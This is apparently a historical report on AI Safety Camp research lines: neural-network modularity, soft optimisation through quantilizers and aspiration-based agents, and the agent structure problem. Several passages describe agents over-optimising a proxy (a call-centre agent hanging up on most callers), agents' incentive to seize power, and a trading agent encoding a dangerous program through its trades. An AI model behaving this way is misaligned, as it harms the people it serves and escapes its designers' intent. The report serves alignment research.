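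The team used this measure but didn't trust it, because a diagram of connections doesn't fully describe a neural network. For example, two strong connections can cancel each other out, so that no information passes between the parts they join. There are also several ways to turn a trained network into a diagram, and the team found that two of them gave very different answers. Daniel Filan, a researcher who had reported modules in larger trained networks, told them that the effect disappeared when his group repeated the work with another measure.

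Measuring shared information directly has its own problem, since two parts that never communicate can still share a lot of information if both receive the same input.

### Changing goals or costly connections

Biologists have proposed several causes of modularity, and the team concentrated on two. One is that goals change piece by piece. An animal might move somewhere colder with the same food, and it will adapt faster if it can change how it keeps warm without changing how it digests. In mathematical terms, modularity makes the search smaller. If the part that has to change contains a tenth of a network's parameters, selection has only a tenth as many to adjust.

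Kashtan and Alon published the main evidence in 2005. They evolved tiny networks that took eight pixels as input and had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides. With a fixed goal, such as detecting a pattern on both sides, the networks were not modular. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs.

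The camp team tried to reproduce this under many different settings and got non-modular networks either way. Their replication wasn't exact, because they used a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduced. They also hadn't attempted Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, which used logic circuits. But they argued, reasonably, that an effect general enough to explain biology shouldn't depend on such details.

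They also saw a flaw in their argument about the size of the search. A tangled network might, by luck, need even fewer changes than a modular one to switch from "and" to "or", and repeating the same switch thousands of times would select for that network. Animals mostly face changes they haven't met before, so the team proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with the same subtasks and never reusing one.

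The other explanation is that modularity arises from pressure to use fewer connections. In 2013 Jeff Clune and colleagues used almost the same eight-pixel task but penalised networks for each connection. Modules appeared even with a fixed goal. When the researchers then changed the goal once, the modular networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones. Combining the penalty with alternating goals made networks even more modular. So pressure to limit connections may create modules, which then help when goals change.

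That is better experimental evidence than the team could find for changing goals alone, but the explanation fits biology less well. Brain wiring takes a lot of resources, but bacteria are modular too, and their signalling molecules don't seem to need many. The team thought distance was a more promising cause, since cells mostly interact with their neighbours and a group that has to cooperate closely can't be very large. According to LessWrong, there was still no generally accepted explanation in February 2025.

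### Ten experiments for other people to run

Only one member of the team was writing code for experiments, so the team had more ideas than it could test. In a post that spring, it described ten experiments and asked readers to run them. One was to penalize connections between distant nodes more heavily. Others included adding noise to the input, looking for modules in untrained networks, and asking Kashtan for his original code to repeat the logic-circuit experiment.

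The new list also included an experiment to test whether networks become more modular as they grow. The idea came partly from an exchange in the comments on an earlier post. A reader suggested that separate parts might be easier to train than a whole network. A team member replied that training scores only the whole network, but that very large networks might still need modules because adjusting so many interacting parameters becomes too hard.

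At least two of the ten were run in some form. The team itself had tested whether modular solutions are "broader", meaning that small changes to the weights harm performance less. Modular solutions did seem broader in simple networks on the eight-pixel task.

A reader ran a small version of the experiment with changing goals, using images that each joined two handwritten digits, x and y. The reader trained some networks to output x + y and others to output ax + by, where a and b changed every ten rounds of training until both were set to 1 for the last ten. To test for modules, the reader replaced one digit, kept the other, and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. Activity should change less in a modular network, because replacing one digit should not affect the part that handles the other. The average change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing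 goals.

That is about a fifth lower, so changing goals seemed to have some effect. But the reader made only about four runs of each kind, training failed completely once or twice, and the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure. Most of the other experiments seem to have no public results. The post was an easy way to get strangers involved, but there were still too few people to do the work.

### The grant and what Bushnaq did next

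McDougall (2022) collected the team's five posts in *Selection Theorems*. The team said the first two came from about ten weeks of part-time work by people who had never done alignment research. In May 2022, while the camp was still running, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable funder of AI safety work, decided to give the three of them $125,000 to investigate the origins of modularity in neural networks.

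Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues (2023) list the award in *long term future fund april 2023 grant recommendations* but give no reasons for it. *Selection Theorems* names the Centre for Effective Altruism as the source of the team's later funding. The Centre and the LTFF belonged to the same parent charity at the time, so this funding is probably the same award.

The fund made two more grants for work on modularity. In September 2022 it gave David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi $26,342 for six months of work, including computing costs, so they may have run some of the listed experiments. In January 2023 it gave Bushnaq $72,560 so that he and one other person could spend six months looking for a mathematical definition of modularity in neural networks. This suggests that a year after the camp began, its members still lacked the definition they had set out to find. The three grants total $223,902.

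By May 2024, Bushnaq was working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour such as deception. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo, had been on another team at the same camp as Bushnaq. They may have met there, but that wouldn't show that the camp led to Bushnaq's job. Arb, a research consultancy, also names him in its assessment of the camp.

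Taking an interpretability job after a modularity project doesn't by itself show that the project's ideas influenced the later work. McDougall later wrote much of the teaching material for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering, which doesn't obviously draw on selection theorems. Bushnaq's case is different because the same idea recurs. In 2022 the team was already asking whether modular solutions are broader, and their fifth post was about what makes a solution broad.

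Near a solution, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises by roughly

½ · (λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + …),

where each δ is a small change to the weights in a different direction and each λ says how much that direction matters. If many of the λs are zero, the weights can change in many ways without harm, and training is more likely to end up at such a solution. In 2024 Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo published a rough argument that modular networks have more of this freedom, along with a way to find modules based on it. This was recognisably the question from the camp, with a new measure in place of Q.

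In 2025, at the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq worked with Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey on splitting a network's weights into simpler components, only a few of which matter for any given input. The aim is similar to that of the modularity project, but the method is very different, since a component can be spread across the whole network instead of forming a cluster of nodes. The camp's influence on this work is also harder to establish. Bushnaq might have come to interpretability without the camp, but he did continue working on its modularity question in his first job in the field.

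## Soft optimisation: one question across four editions

Bushnaq continued his work on modularity in a job, while camp participants worked on another question for four editions in a row: how can an agent pursue an imperfect goal without optimising for it too hard? Jeremy Gillen led a project on it in 2023, Jobst Heitzig led projects in 2024 and 2026, and Benjamin Kolb, who had been on Gillen's team, led one in 2025.

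The question comes from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone strongly optimises it. Suppose two plans are each worth 5, and a measure independently scores each one 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The measure is right on average for either plan alone. But picking the plan with the higher score favours overestimates, so the chosen plan scores 7 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Its score averages 6, although the plan is still worth 5.

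Picking the top-scoring option can do harm as well as disappoint. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 ways of handling a call and scores each by how many calls it closes. For 999 of them, the score equals the true value, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The last is to hang up at once, which scores 500 but is worth −1,000. A method picked at random is worth about 49 on average, while the top-scoring method is to hang up on every caller, at a value of −1,000.

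The two cases differ in how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this is what matters in general. If very large gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, optimising the measure can make things worse.

### Choosing from the top tenth

Soft optimisation is any method that deliberately limits how hard an agent optimises. The best-known version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ that people trust, such as one that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that at random according to γ.

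Taylor's guarantee follows in two steps. The quantilizer throws away all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q for every action a,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that a does and the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

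Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1. The designer doesn't have to know which action is harmful, only that the base distribution rarely takes it. In the call centre, with a random choice among the 1,000 methods as the base, the results are:

| How the method is chosen | Chance of hanging up | Expected harm | Average true value |
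|---|---|---|---|
| At random (q = 1) | 0.1% | 1 | 49 |
| From the top tenth (q = 0.1) | 1% | 10 | 84 |
| From the top hundredth (q = 0.01) | 10% | 100 | −10 |
| Highest score | 100% | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Taylor also proved that no strategy achieves a higher expected score under the same guarantee. A strategy that keeps the guarantee for every possible kind of harm can't give any action a probability above γ(a)/q. Its expected score is therefore highest when it gives that maximum to the top-scoring actions, as a quantilizer does.

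*Another view of quantilizers* connects this to Goodhart's law. If a designer knows only that the score is accurate on average over the base distribution, and wants the best worst-case result, the best choice is either to use a quantilizer or to do nothing.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If each of two decisions uses q = 1/8, a harmful pair of choices can become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, whereas quantilizing over pairs would limit the increase to a factor of 8. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and runs them as software. Each trade is ordinary, but a long enough series could encode a dangerous program.

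According to *When to use quantilization*, the right choice of method also depends on the kind of hidden consequences actions can have. Quantilizing is right when actions can turn out much worse than their scores but not much better. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximising may do better. If hidden effects can be enormous in both directions, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee, because a quantilizer may multiply the harms of ordinary behaviour while losing its unmeasured benefits.

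The designer still has to choose q. In the call centre, the top tenth does well and the top hundredth does worse than chance, but a designer who knew that would already know about hanging up. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't give a value for q.

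Gillen had suggested a way to get one in January 2023, while working under John Wentworth, who had mentored the modularity team. The idea was to measure how reliable the agent's picture of its goal is in ordinary situations and calculate q from that, so that an agent with a poorer picture would optimise less. One reader worried less about the mathematics than about the designers, who would always be tempted to allow a bit more optimisation because each small increase would bring a gain and do little visible harm.

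### The 2023 team turns to foundations

Gillen brought the subject to AISC8 two months later. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* advertised the project for 4 March to 18 June. The camp's later statistics give the edition's start date as 4 January, which doesn't fit the advertised three and a half months. The team members were Kolb, Simon Fischer, Juan Azcarreta Ortiz, Danilo Naiff and Cecilia Wood. They planned to study variations on the quantilizer, starting from the intuition that an agent unsure of its goal has reason to hold back.

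They instead spent most of the time on long discussions about the foundations of agency and on a series of toy examples, which Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) described in *AISC team report*, published nine days after the programme ended. (Kolb posted as benjaminko.) The team's initial intuition turned out to be wrong as it stood.

Let U be the score, V the true value, and suppose that the agent's beliefs about how they are related are well calibrated. It can then work out the expected true value of each action, given the scores it has seen, and choose

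a* = the action that maximises E[V(a) | U].

No other choice, including a random pick from the top tenth, has a higher expected value. An agent that understands the two-plan example expects a plan that scores 7 to be worth 5, so it isn't disappointed. The calculation already accounts for its uncertainty, so the agent has no further reason to hold back.

In one of the team's examples, the true values all lay within half a unit of zero, while the typical error varied from action to action and was often several units. The expected true value was highest for scores only slightly above zero, then fell back towards zero as scores rose. This is because a modest score probably belongs to an action with a small error, so it carries some information about the action's true value, while a huge score almost certainly comes from an action with a huge error and carries almost none. To maximise expected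 value, the agent should therefore pass over the actions with the highest scores.

Fischer and colleagues also varied the shapes of the two distributions. The expected true value kept rising with the score unless the errors had tails that were both heavier than those of the true values and at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's later theorem. When the team combined several sources of error with different averages, the expected true value rose and fell repeatedly as the score increased, so even a middling score could be a bad sign.

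All this assumes beliefs that no real agent will have. A good prior, the set of beliefs an agent has before it sees any evidence, is hard to write down, and exact updating takes too much computation. Beliefs about values are especially hard to get right because the agent may get no reliable feedback on them once it is in use. The agent will therefore maximise an approximation of the expected true value, which is itself a proxy subject to Goodhart's law. It could hold further beliefs about the errors in its beliefs, but the team thought those would have the same problem.

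They illustrated the difficulty with a simulation containing safe actions, whose scores were close to their true values, and unsafe actions, whose scores were mostly noise. An agent with correct beliefs could avoid the unsafe actions, but when its beliefs were only estimates, the unsafe actions brought back the Goodhart effect.

So soft optimisation is still useful as protection against mistaken beliefs, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. This is a modest result, since the argument for maximising expected value is standard decision theory, and the team admitted it was still confused about what would make a prior correct. But the result corrected the project's premise and raised the practical question of which methods work well when the agent's beliefs are wrong. The team said it was still working on experiments.

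One of the report's two smaller results is that ordinary neural network training is already a form of soft optimisation. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a network using small random samples of data, and with a constant step size it keeps moving around near the best solution without ever settling there. But nobody chose the amount of movement to protect against a bad goal, so it offers little reassurance.

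The other concerns quantilizers with many adjustable parameters. Near a minimum of the loss, the share of the quantilizer's options that beat its threshold t by at least δ is about

(1 − δ/t)^(d/2),

where d is the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters, fewer than one option in a hundred is even 1 per cent better than the threshold. A quantilizer of this kind would nearly always pick something that only just qualifies.

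### Abram Demski's objection

The team's doubts about priors drew on an earlier essay by Abram Demski, who had co-written the introduction to embedded agency. Demski argued that Bayesian uncertainty doesn't defeat Goodhart's law, because a single imperfect goal is unsafe to maximise and a weighted average of many imperfect goals is another imperfect goal.

Demski pointed out that the average can be unsafe even if the true goal is somewhere in the mixture, contrary to the usual reply. Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely. A cautious plan is worth 6 under each of them, while an extreme plan is worth 10 under two of them and 0 under the third. The extreme plan has the higher average, 6.67, so the agent chooses it. If the third goal is the true one, people get nothing. Only a goal with more than half the weight is sure to be at least partly satisfied, and Demski doubted that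 human preferences would appear in the mixture as an exact goal.

In the comments, a reader argued that an uncertain AI would check with people before doing anything that would be very bad under one of its plausible goals. Demski agreed that it would investigate, but said it would eventually be left with goals that no available evidence could separate, and would then put its full effort into maximising their average. Familiar plans tend to do reasonably well under all the goals, but there are far more unfamiliar plans, and the highest average is probably among them. Those are also the plans whose scores vary most from goal to goal, and for which the agent's estimates are least reliable.

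Demski's argument is persuasive against the claim that uncertainty makes an agent safe, but it gives weaker support to any particular remedy. He found quantilizers attractive because they allow more optimisation when the score is more accurate, but didn't present them as the final answer. A reader of Gillen's January post raised the related difficulty that almost any way of restraining an agent is the best response to some imagined worst case. The choice between methods then depends on which worst case resembles the real world, which can't be determined by mathematics alone.

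### Aiming for a target

Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, proposed giving up maximising altogether. *SatisfIA*, the call for team members for AISC9, gave the example of asking an AI butler for 100 to 150 millilitres of tea at 70 to 80°C, ready within ten minutes, for at most a dollar, with at least 95 per cent probability. Heitzig called such constraints aspirations. A maximiser would instead try to make as much tea as possible, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

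In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. This is stricter than satisficing, the older idea of accepting anything above a threshold. A satisficer with a minimum of three apples may still collect as many as it can.

One bad way to hit an average is to switch at random between the highest and lowest possible results. *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a forum post by Heitzig, Simon Dima and Fischer, gives the example of an agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could toss a suitably weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The post's algorithm is meant to allow more moderate actions:

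1. For each action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible after taking it.
2. Give each action its own target, which is the overall target if that lies within the action's range and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the overall target and one whose target is no lower. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
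4. After seeing the result, set a new target at the same relative position in the new range, and start again.

Suppose the agent's target is 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market and buy one or two packs of three, so walking has a range of 3 to 6. The target is 0 for staying at home and 3 for walking. The agent walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack if it does, which gives an average of 5/6 · 3 = 2.5 apples.

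The agent could also take a bus that has only a two-thirds chance of reaching the market in time, which gives a range of 2 to 4. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way along this range, so the agent can take the bus for certain. If it arrives in time, its new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. The overall average is 2/3 · 3.75, which is again 2.5.

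The proof works backwards from the last decision. The random choice in step 3 preserves the average by construction, and the rescaling in step 4 preserves it because it is linear. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable at the start, the agent hits the target on average.

Individual results can still miss the target. With the bus, the agent comes home with no apples a third of the time, three half the time and six the rest of the time. Step 2 can reduce this spread because it keeps the target unchanged where possible. For example, an agent that can buy at most one apple a day and wants one apple over two days keeps a target of 1 whichever action it takes first, and ends up with exactly one. If it rescaled the target to each action's range, it would buy an apple with probability one half each day, and would end up with none a quarter of the time and two a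 quarter of the time.

The algorithm also leaves open which two actions to pick in step 3. A reader suggested drawing them from a mostly safe set instead of searching for the closest match to the target, since such a search could be another form of intense optimisation, and one of the developers agreed. Most of the safety would have to come from how the agent chooses those actions, and the developers did not claim that having a target was enough. *Informal introduction*, the opening post of the series, describes the work as related to quantilizers but largely complementary.

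### From one quantity to several

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collected the posts in late March, while AISC9 was still running. A later post replaced the single target with an interval. *Outlook* sketched how to handle several quantities at once, and that sketch became an academic paper.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, gave the agent a set of acceptable results. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than a euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost c, the acceptable set is every combination with

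o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10.

The agent never combines the three quantities into one score, so it has no single number to push to an extreme.

The set of all achievable averages can have a very complicated shape, which makes it hard to compute with. For d quantities, Dima and colleagues replaced it with a simpler shape that has d + 1 corners (a triangle for two quantities, a tetrahedron for three), where each corner is the result of a known policy. At each step the agent may pick one candidate action by any rule it likes, including a safety rule. It then picks d + 1 other actions that can correct for the first in different directions, and randomises among them all, giving the first as much probability as the target allows.

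The preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the world model. This improves on the forum posts, because most requests that people care about involve more than one quantity. But the guarantee still concerns averages and still assumes that the agent never returns to an earlier state. It also still assumes that the model is correct, so the approach handles a badly specified reward better than an inaccurate world model.

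### Testing quantilizers in 2025

Kolb returned for AISC10 with the experimental question the 2023 team had left open. Kolb's proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, aimed to make quantilizers usable in training. A program can imitate a quantilizer by drawing many samples from the base distribution and keeping the best, but if good behaviour is rare, it would have to draw an impractical number of samples.

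The method starts from a reference policy p, which plays the part of the base distribution. For a language model this could be the model before reinforcement learning. Write τ for a whole sequence of actions and events, r for its total reward and β for a chosen threshold. The ideal agent samples from

p(τ | r ≥ β),

the reference policy's own behaviour, restricted to the cases in which it scores at least β. This is a quantilizer whose q is the probability that the reference policy reaches β.

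The standard method, which companies have long used to train chatbots, also keeps a model near its reference policy. It subtracts a penalty for moving away, and the result is a policy proportional to

p(τ) · exp(r / λ),

where a larger λ means more caution. Nothing limits how much more likely a single action can become. In the call centre, λ = 50 is quite cautious as far as the 999 honest methods go, since it raises their average value only from 50 to 66. But hanging up scores 500, and exp(500/50) is about 22,000, so the agent hangs up on 87 per cent of callers. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 hangs up on 1 per cent.

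Kolb planned to reach the quantilizer gradually. He would first put a smooth cap on the reward, so that anything earned beyond β counted for almost nothing, and run a standard algorithm as before. The cap could become sharper during training. One complication is that the agent has to keep track of how much it has already earned, because the value of the next reward depends on how far away the threshold is. Chance is a second complication, because an agent whose only goal is to reach β will take risks if no safe action is enough and avoid them if one is.

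The team of five found it hard to design fair tests, which need a sensible reference policy and a score that becomes misleading when optimised too hard. They settled on two, one in ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning and one in which a language model gives a single response. The quantilizer variant beat the standard method in both.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The team doesn't give the size of the difference in its summary, and we can't tell from two set-ups that suit the method how well it would work elsewhere. Experimenters can also see which threshold works best in a test because they know the true goal. Outside the test, choosing β is the same unsolved problem as choosing q. Still, this part-time online team added two experiments on a theoretical idea from 2015 that had seen few in ten years.

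### Human power as a goal

Heitzig's plan for the 2026 project at AISC11 brought maximising back in a limited form. The aim was to design and implement software agents that would "softly" maximise a measure of humanity's total long-term power, meaning roughly how able people are to achieve whatever goals they might have.

Heitzig had two reasons. An agent that maximises a mistaken idea of human welfare is subject to Goodhart's law, and almost any agent with a strong goal has an incentive to seize power. An agent whose goal is for people to have power should have less incentive to take it from them. It also wouldn't need to know what people want, because the measure of power covers a very wide range of possible goals. But it would need a good model of the world and estimates of people's habits, social norms and how rationally people act.

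This replaces one difficult measurement with another. A measure of power is still a proxy, and people with many options can be miserable or use their power against each other. The agent must not push this measure to an extreme either, so the project depends on soft optimisation as much as Gillen's did.

### Who came back

Kolb is the clearest case of a participant who kept working on the question. He joined in 2023, returned as a lead in 2025, and wrote that the earlier project had inspired his proposal. He was also writing a master's thesis on the family of algorithms he wanted to adapt, so he would probably have worked on something similar anyway. The camp more plausibly explains his interest in applying those algorithms to quantilizers, and it gave him four people to work with.

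Fischer has a longer published record. He was the first-named author of the 2023 report, and he co-wrote two of Heitzig's posts the following spring and the paper on several quantities that summer. The paper lists him as an "Independent Researcher" in Cologne, with co-authors in Paris, Potsdam and London. Connecting theorists in different cities is close to what the online format was supposed to do. His co-authorship shows that he joined Heitzig's project, but not that he applied to the camp a second time.

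A third member of Gillen's team, Naiff, came back to the camp in 2025, but to work on interpretability rather than soft optimisation. Three of the six members returned, which is a high rate for an unpaid team, though the number is too small to generalise from.

The four consecutive projects are connected, but more loosely than their sequence might suggest. Kolb's project grew directly out of Gillen's. Heitzig's had a different starting point, and its main link to the 2023 team is Fischer. Heitzig is an established researcher with his own programme and would probably have pursued the project without the camp.

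## Does strong optimisation imply an agent? A 2024 team and its successor

Gillen and Heitzig looked for ways to restrain an optimiser. Another team at AISC9, in early 2024, asked what a system must contain to optimise well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher and former MIRI fellow, led the project. The six team members were Einar Urdshals, Tyler Tracy, Jasmina Nasufi, Mateusz Bagiński, Amaury Lorin and Alfred Harwood, and they worked a few hours a week. Altair later started a small research group called Dovetail, which Harwood now helps to lead.

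The team asked whether a policy that does well across many environments must contain something like beliefs, goals and planning. A positive answer would be a selection theorem. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question, within agent foundations, to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. John Wentworth later described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

In the team's final presentation, *What structure is and why it matters*, Altair argued that ability alone doesn't make a system dangerous. Data centres use huge amounts of computing power to serve images, and nobody fears them. People worry about a system that has a goal and searches for ways to reach it, and that worry concerns the system's internal structure. But its behaviour is much easier to observe, for example by running it on a benchmark. A theorem connecting behaviour to internal structure would support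 the worry or show that it was misplaced. Altair thought a disproof would be just as exciting.

### Environments, policies and performance

Altair set out the problem in April 2024 in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The working idea of agent structure had three parts: a model of the world that improves with new observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict what each action would lead to, and a representation of values used to choose the action with the best predicted outcome. An ideal agent would do all this perfectly for every possible world and action, which no real machine can do. The team was interested in the much larger set of systems that do it roughly.

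A policy and an environment interact in a loop. At each step the environment sends the policy an observation, which for simplicity is 0 or 1. The policy updates its memory and sends back an action, also 0 or 1, and the environment changes in response. The score depends on the environment's full state, but the policy sees only the observations. Altair kept the policy outside its environment, as a player is outside a video game, because making it part of the environment (embedded agency) would have made the problem substantially harder.

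The policy has to be tested on a varied class of environments. If the class contained only mazes without loops, and success meant reaching the exit, the rule "keep to the left-hand wall" would always succeed, but nobody would call that an agent.

Performance, perf(π, t), is a single number that measures how well policy π has done by time t across all the environments. The natural choice is expected utility, which requires a score for each state and a weight for each environment. Altair suspected that a ranking of states might be enough, but didn't know when such a ranking would make it possible to compare collections of histories. Scoring policies by expected utility doesn't assume that strong optimisers are agents, since a policy can raise its score without maximising anything internally.

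### The giant lookup table

Next, we discard every policy whose performance is below some threshold r. At least one of the remaining policies doesn't have agent structure. For any policy that performs well, there is a table that lists every possible sequence of observations and the action the policy would take after each one. The table behaves identically but has no beliefs and makes no plans.

Altair's remedy relies on the table's size. With two possible observations per step, a table that covers every sequence of up to t steps needs

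2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ = 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 2 rows.

That is 2,046 rows for ten steps and about 2.2 trillion for forty. A program that works out its actions stays roughly the same length however long it runs. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, a post by a member of the team, starts from the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. Somebody could store the numbers one by one, but each number also describes the one before (21 is "one 2, one 1", which gives 1211), and that rule takes only a line or two to write and produces the whole sequence.

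So Altair added a limit n on the length of a policy's description:

POL(t, r, n) = all policies π with perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n.

The length limit n excludes lookup tables that are too long, and any shorter program that behaves the same way must exploit a pattern. The hope is that in a varied enough class of environments, the only pattern worth exploiting is the one an agent uses. Altair required n to be at least the length of an actual agent, because a program restricted to, say, ten lines can't do much.

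This rules out the pure table, but mixtures seem harder to exclude. A real policy might combine a few crude rules with stored answers for the most common situations, and be no longer than an agent. Altair's talk did mention ruling out stored answers as well, but only through the same limit on length, and an agent capable enough to worry about might also have a very long description. With trained networks, people probably care more about how much memorisation fits under such a limit than about whether a complete table does.

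### The statement Altair hoped to prove

The last ingredient is a function struct(π) that measures how agent-like a policy is inside, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair also replaced the threshold r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance, because only finitely many scores are possible by time t and a rising threshold would eventually exclude everything. The desired theorem would supply a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

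struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

with ε shrinking to 0 as runs get longer and performance approaches the ideal. Given a network's size, how long it ran and how well it did, someone could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have. (Altair's formula sends δ to infinity, which looks like a leftover from the version with r. A shortfall should go to zero.)

Altair listed weaker versions in case this one is false. In one, the length of the run is fixed and only the performance improves. That version can't hold for every n, because a large enough n allows the full table again, which performs perfectly but has no structure. The length of the run has to grow as well, so that any table eventually becomes too big.

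The team proved none of this. Altair deliberately avoided calling it a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be definitely true or false, and perf, len and especially struct were still undefined. At the end of the camp the team was learning algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They hoped to use it to measure how many bits separate a given program from an agent.

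### World models from behaviour alone

Altair had mentioned a more modest possible theorem, that policies which perform well end up containing a model of their environment. A year later, a team at Google DeepMind proved something of this form. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can be given many different goals, each made of sub-goals to complete in order. They assumed that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the best possible policy. The agent's choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

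√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a robot has to push it ten times. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons to commit to a goal, either "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times". A competent robot chooses the more likely goal. For k = 6 that is "more than 6", with a probability of 65 per cent. For k = 7 it is "at most 7", at 62 per cent. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 learns that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot. More pushes make the estimate more accurate. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001.

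Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that optimise only for the immediate effect of their next action. Even a perfect agent of that kind provides no useful information about the probabilities. A world model is necessary only when goals take several steps.

The theorem treats the agent as a black box. A giant lookup table that pressed the right buttons would pass the same test, and the observer could extract the same probabilities from it. "Contains" therefore means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. Altair was asking how the agent works, so this part of the agent structure problem remains unsolved, along with planning and values.

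Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), working at Dovetail, removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. When an agent randomises, the observer looks at which button it presses more often. This requires δ to be below one half, because exactly one of the two bets comes true and an agent that tossed a coin between them would succeed half the time without knowing anything about the door. The estimates are less precise than for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent only at goals that combine two alternatives, a much smaller set than the original theorem assumed.

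### A theorem that does exclude the table

Altair had suggested a second way to rule out lookup tables, which was to keep enlarging the class of environments until any finite table runs out of rows. Winter Cross, also at Dovetail, made this precise in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*.

Cross's environments grow in layers, each adding new states and goals to the previous ones. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals, and its robustness is how fast that sum grows as layers are added. A lookup table here has finitely many rows and one default action for everything else. Suppose the Nth layer adds N new tasks, and always turning left succeeds at exactly one of them. A table with a million correct rows that otherwise turns left does well at first, but eventually gains only one success per layer. A policy that solves half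 the tasks in each new layer gains N/2 successes from the Nth layer, so it eventually overtakes the table, however many rows the table has. In general, a table is no more robust than its default action.

A policy more robust than every constant action therefore isn't a lookup table, so at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. Cross assumed that every policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Such a machine can sort infinitely many inputs only by using loops, so it must contain at least two distinct loops, one for each of these actions.

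This is a real but tiny step from behaviour to internal structure. A thermostat that turns the heating on after a low reading and off after a high one already has the required loops. Cross acknowledged that the feature is far from making a policy an agent, and proposed repeating the argument for more powerful machines or for environments with more structure. No one, including Cross, seems to have defined struct.

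### How Dovetail works

In a 2025 retrospective, *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair wrote that he had led the camp project partly to find out whether he should be leading and mentoring other researchers. He thought the team spent most of the three months getting up to speed and had too little time left for research.

He tried again that autumn with $60,000 from the LTFF and offered to pay people to work with him. Fourteen people applied and he accepted three. One member of the camp team joined automatically, almost certainly Harwood, who is the only one of the six listed in Dovetail's *Contributors*. By mid-February 2025 the four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours in total, or about 250 each. The camp's minimum that year came to about 75 hours per person.

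They published four explanations of other people's results, two posts with small results of their own and two opinion pieces. Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes a post on how much longer a lookup table must be than a program that computes the same function, and a new version of a 1970 theorem about whether a good regulator must model the system it regulates. There were no papers, and Altair wrote that in three years of research he had not produced a result. He thought experimental projects fit into three months better, because a team can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up whatever it finds.

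Later cohorts have received money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Joar Skalse, from the Newcomb team, has another of the 15. The table draws on Altair's figures for the first fellowship and the adverts for the next two, Dovetail (2025) and Dovetail (2026).

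| Advertised | Funder | Pay | Length | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | LTFF | $25 an hour | 3 months, then extended by 4 | No stated limit on location |
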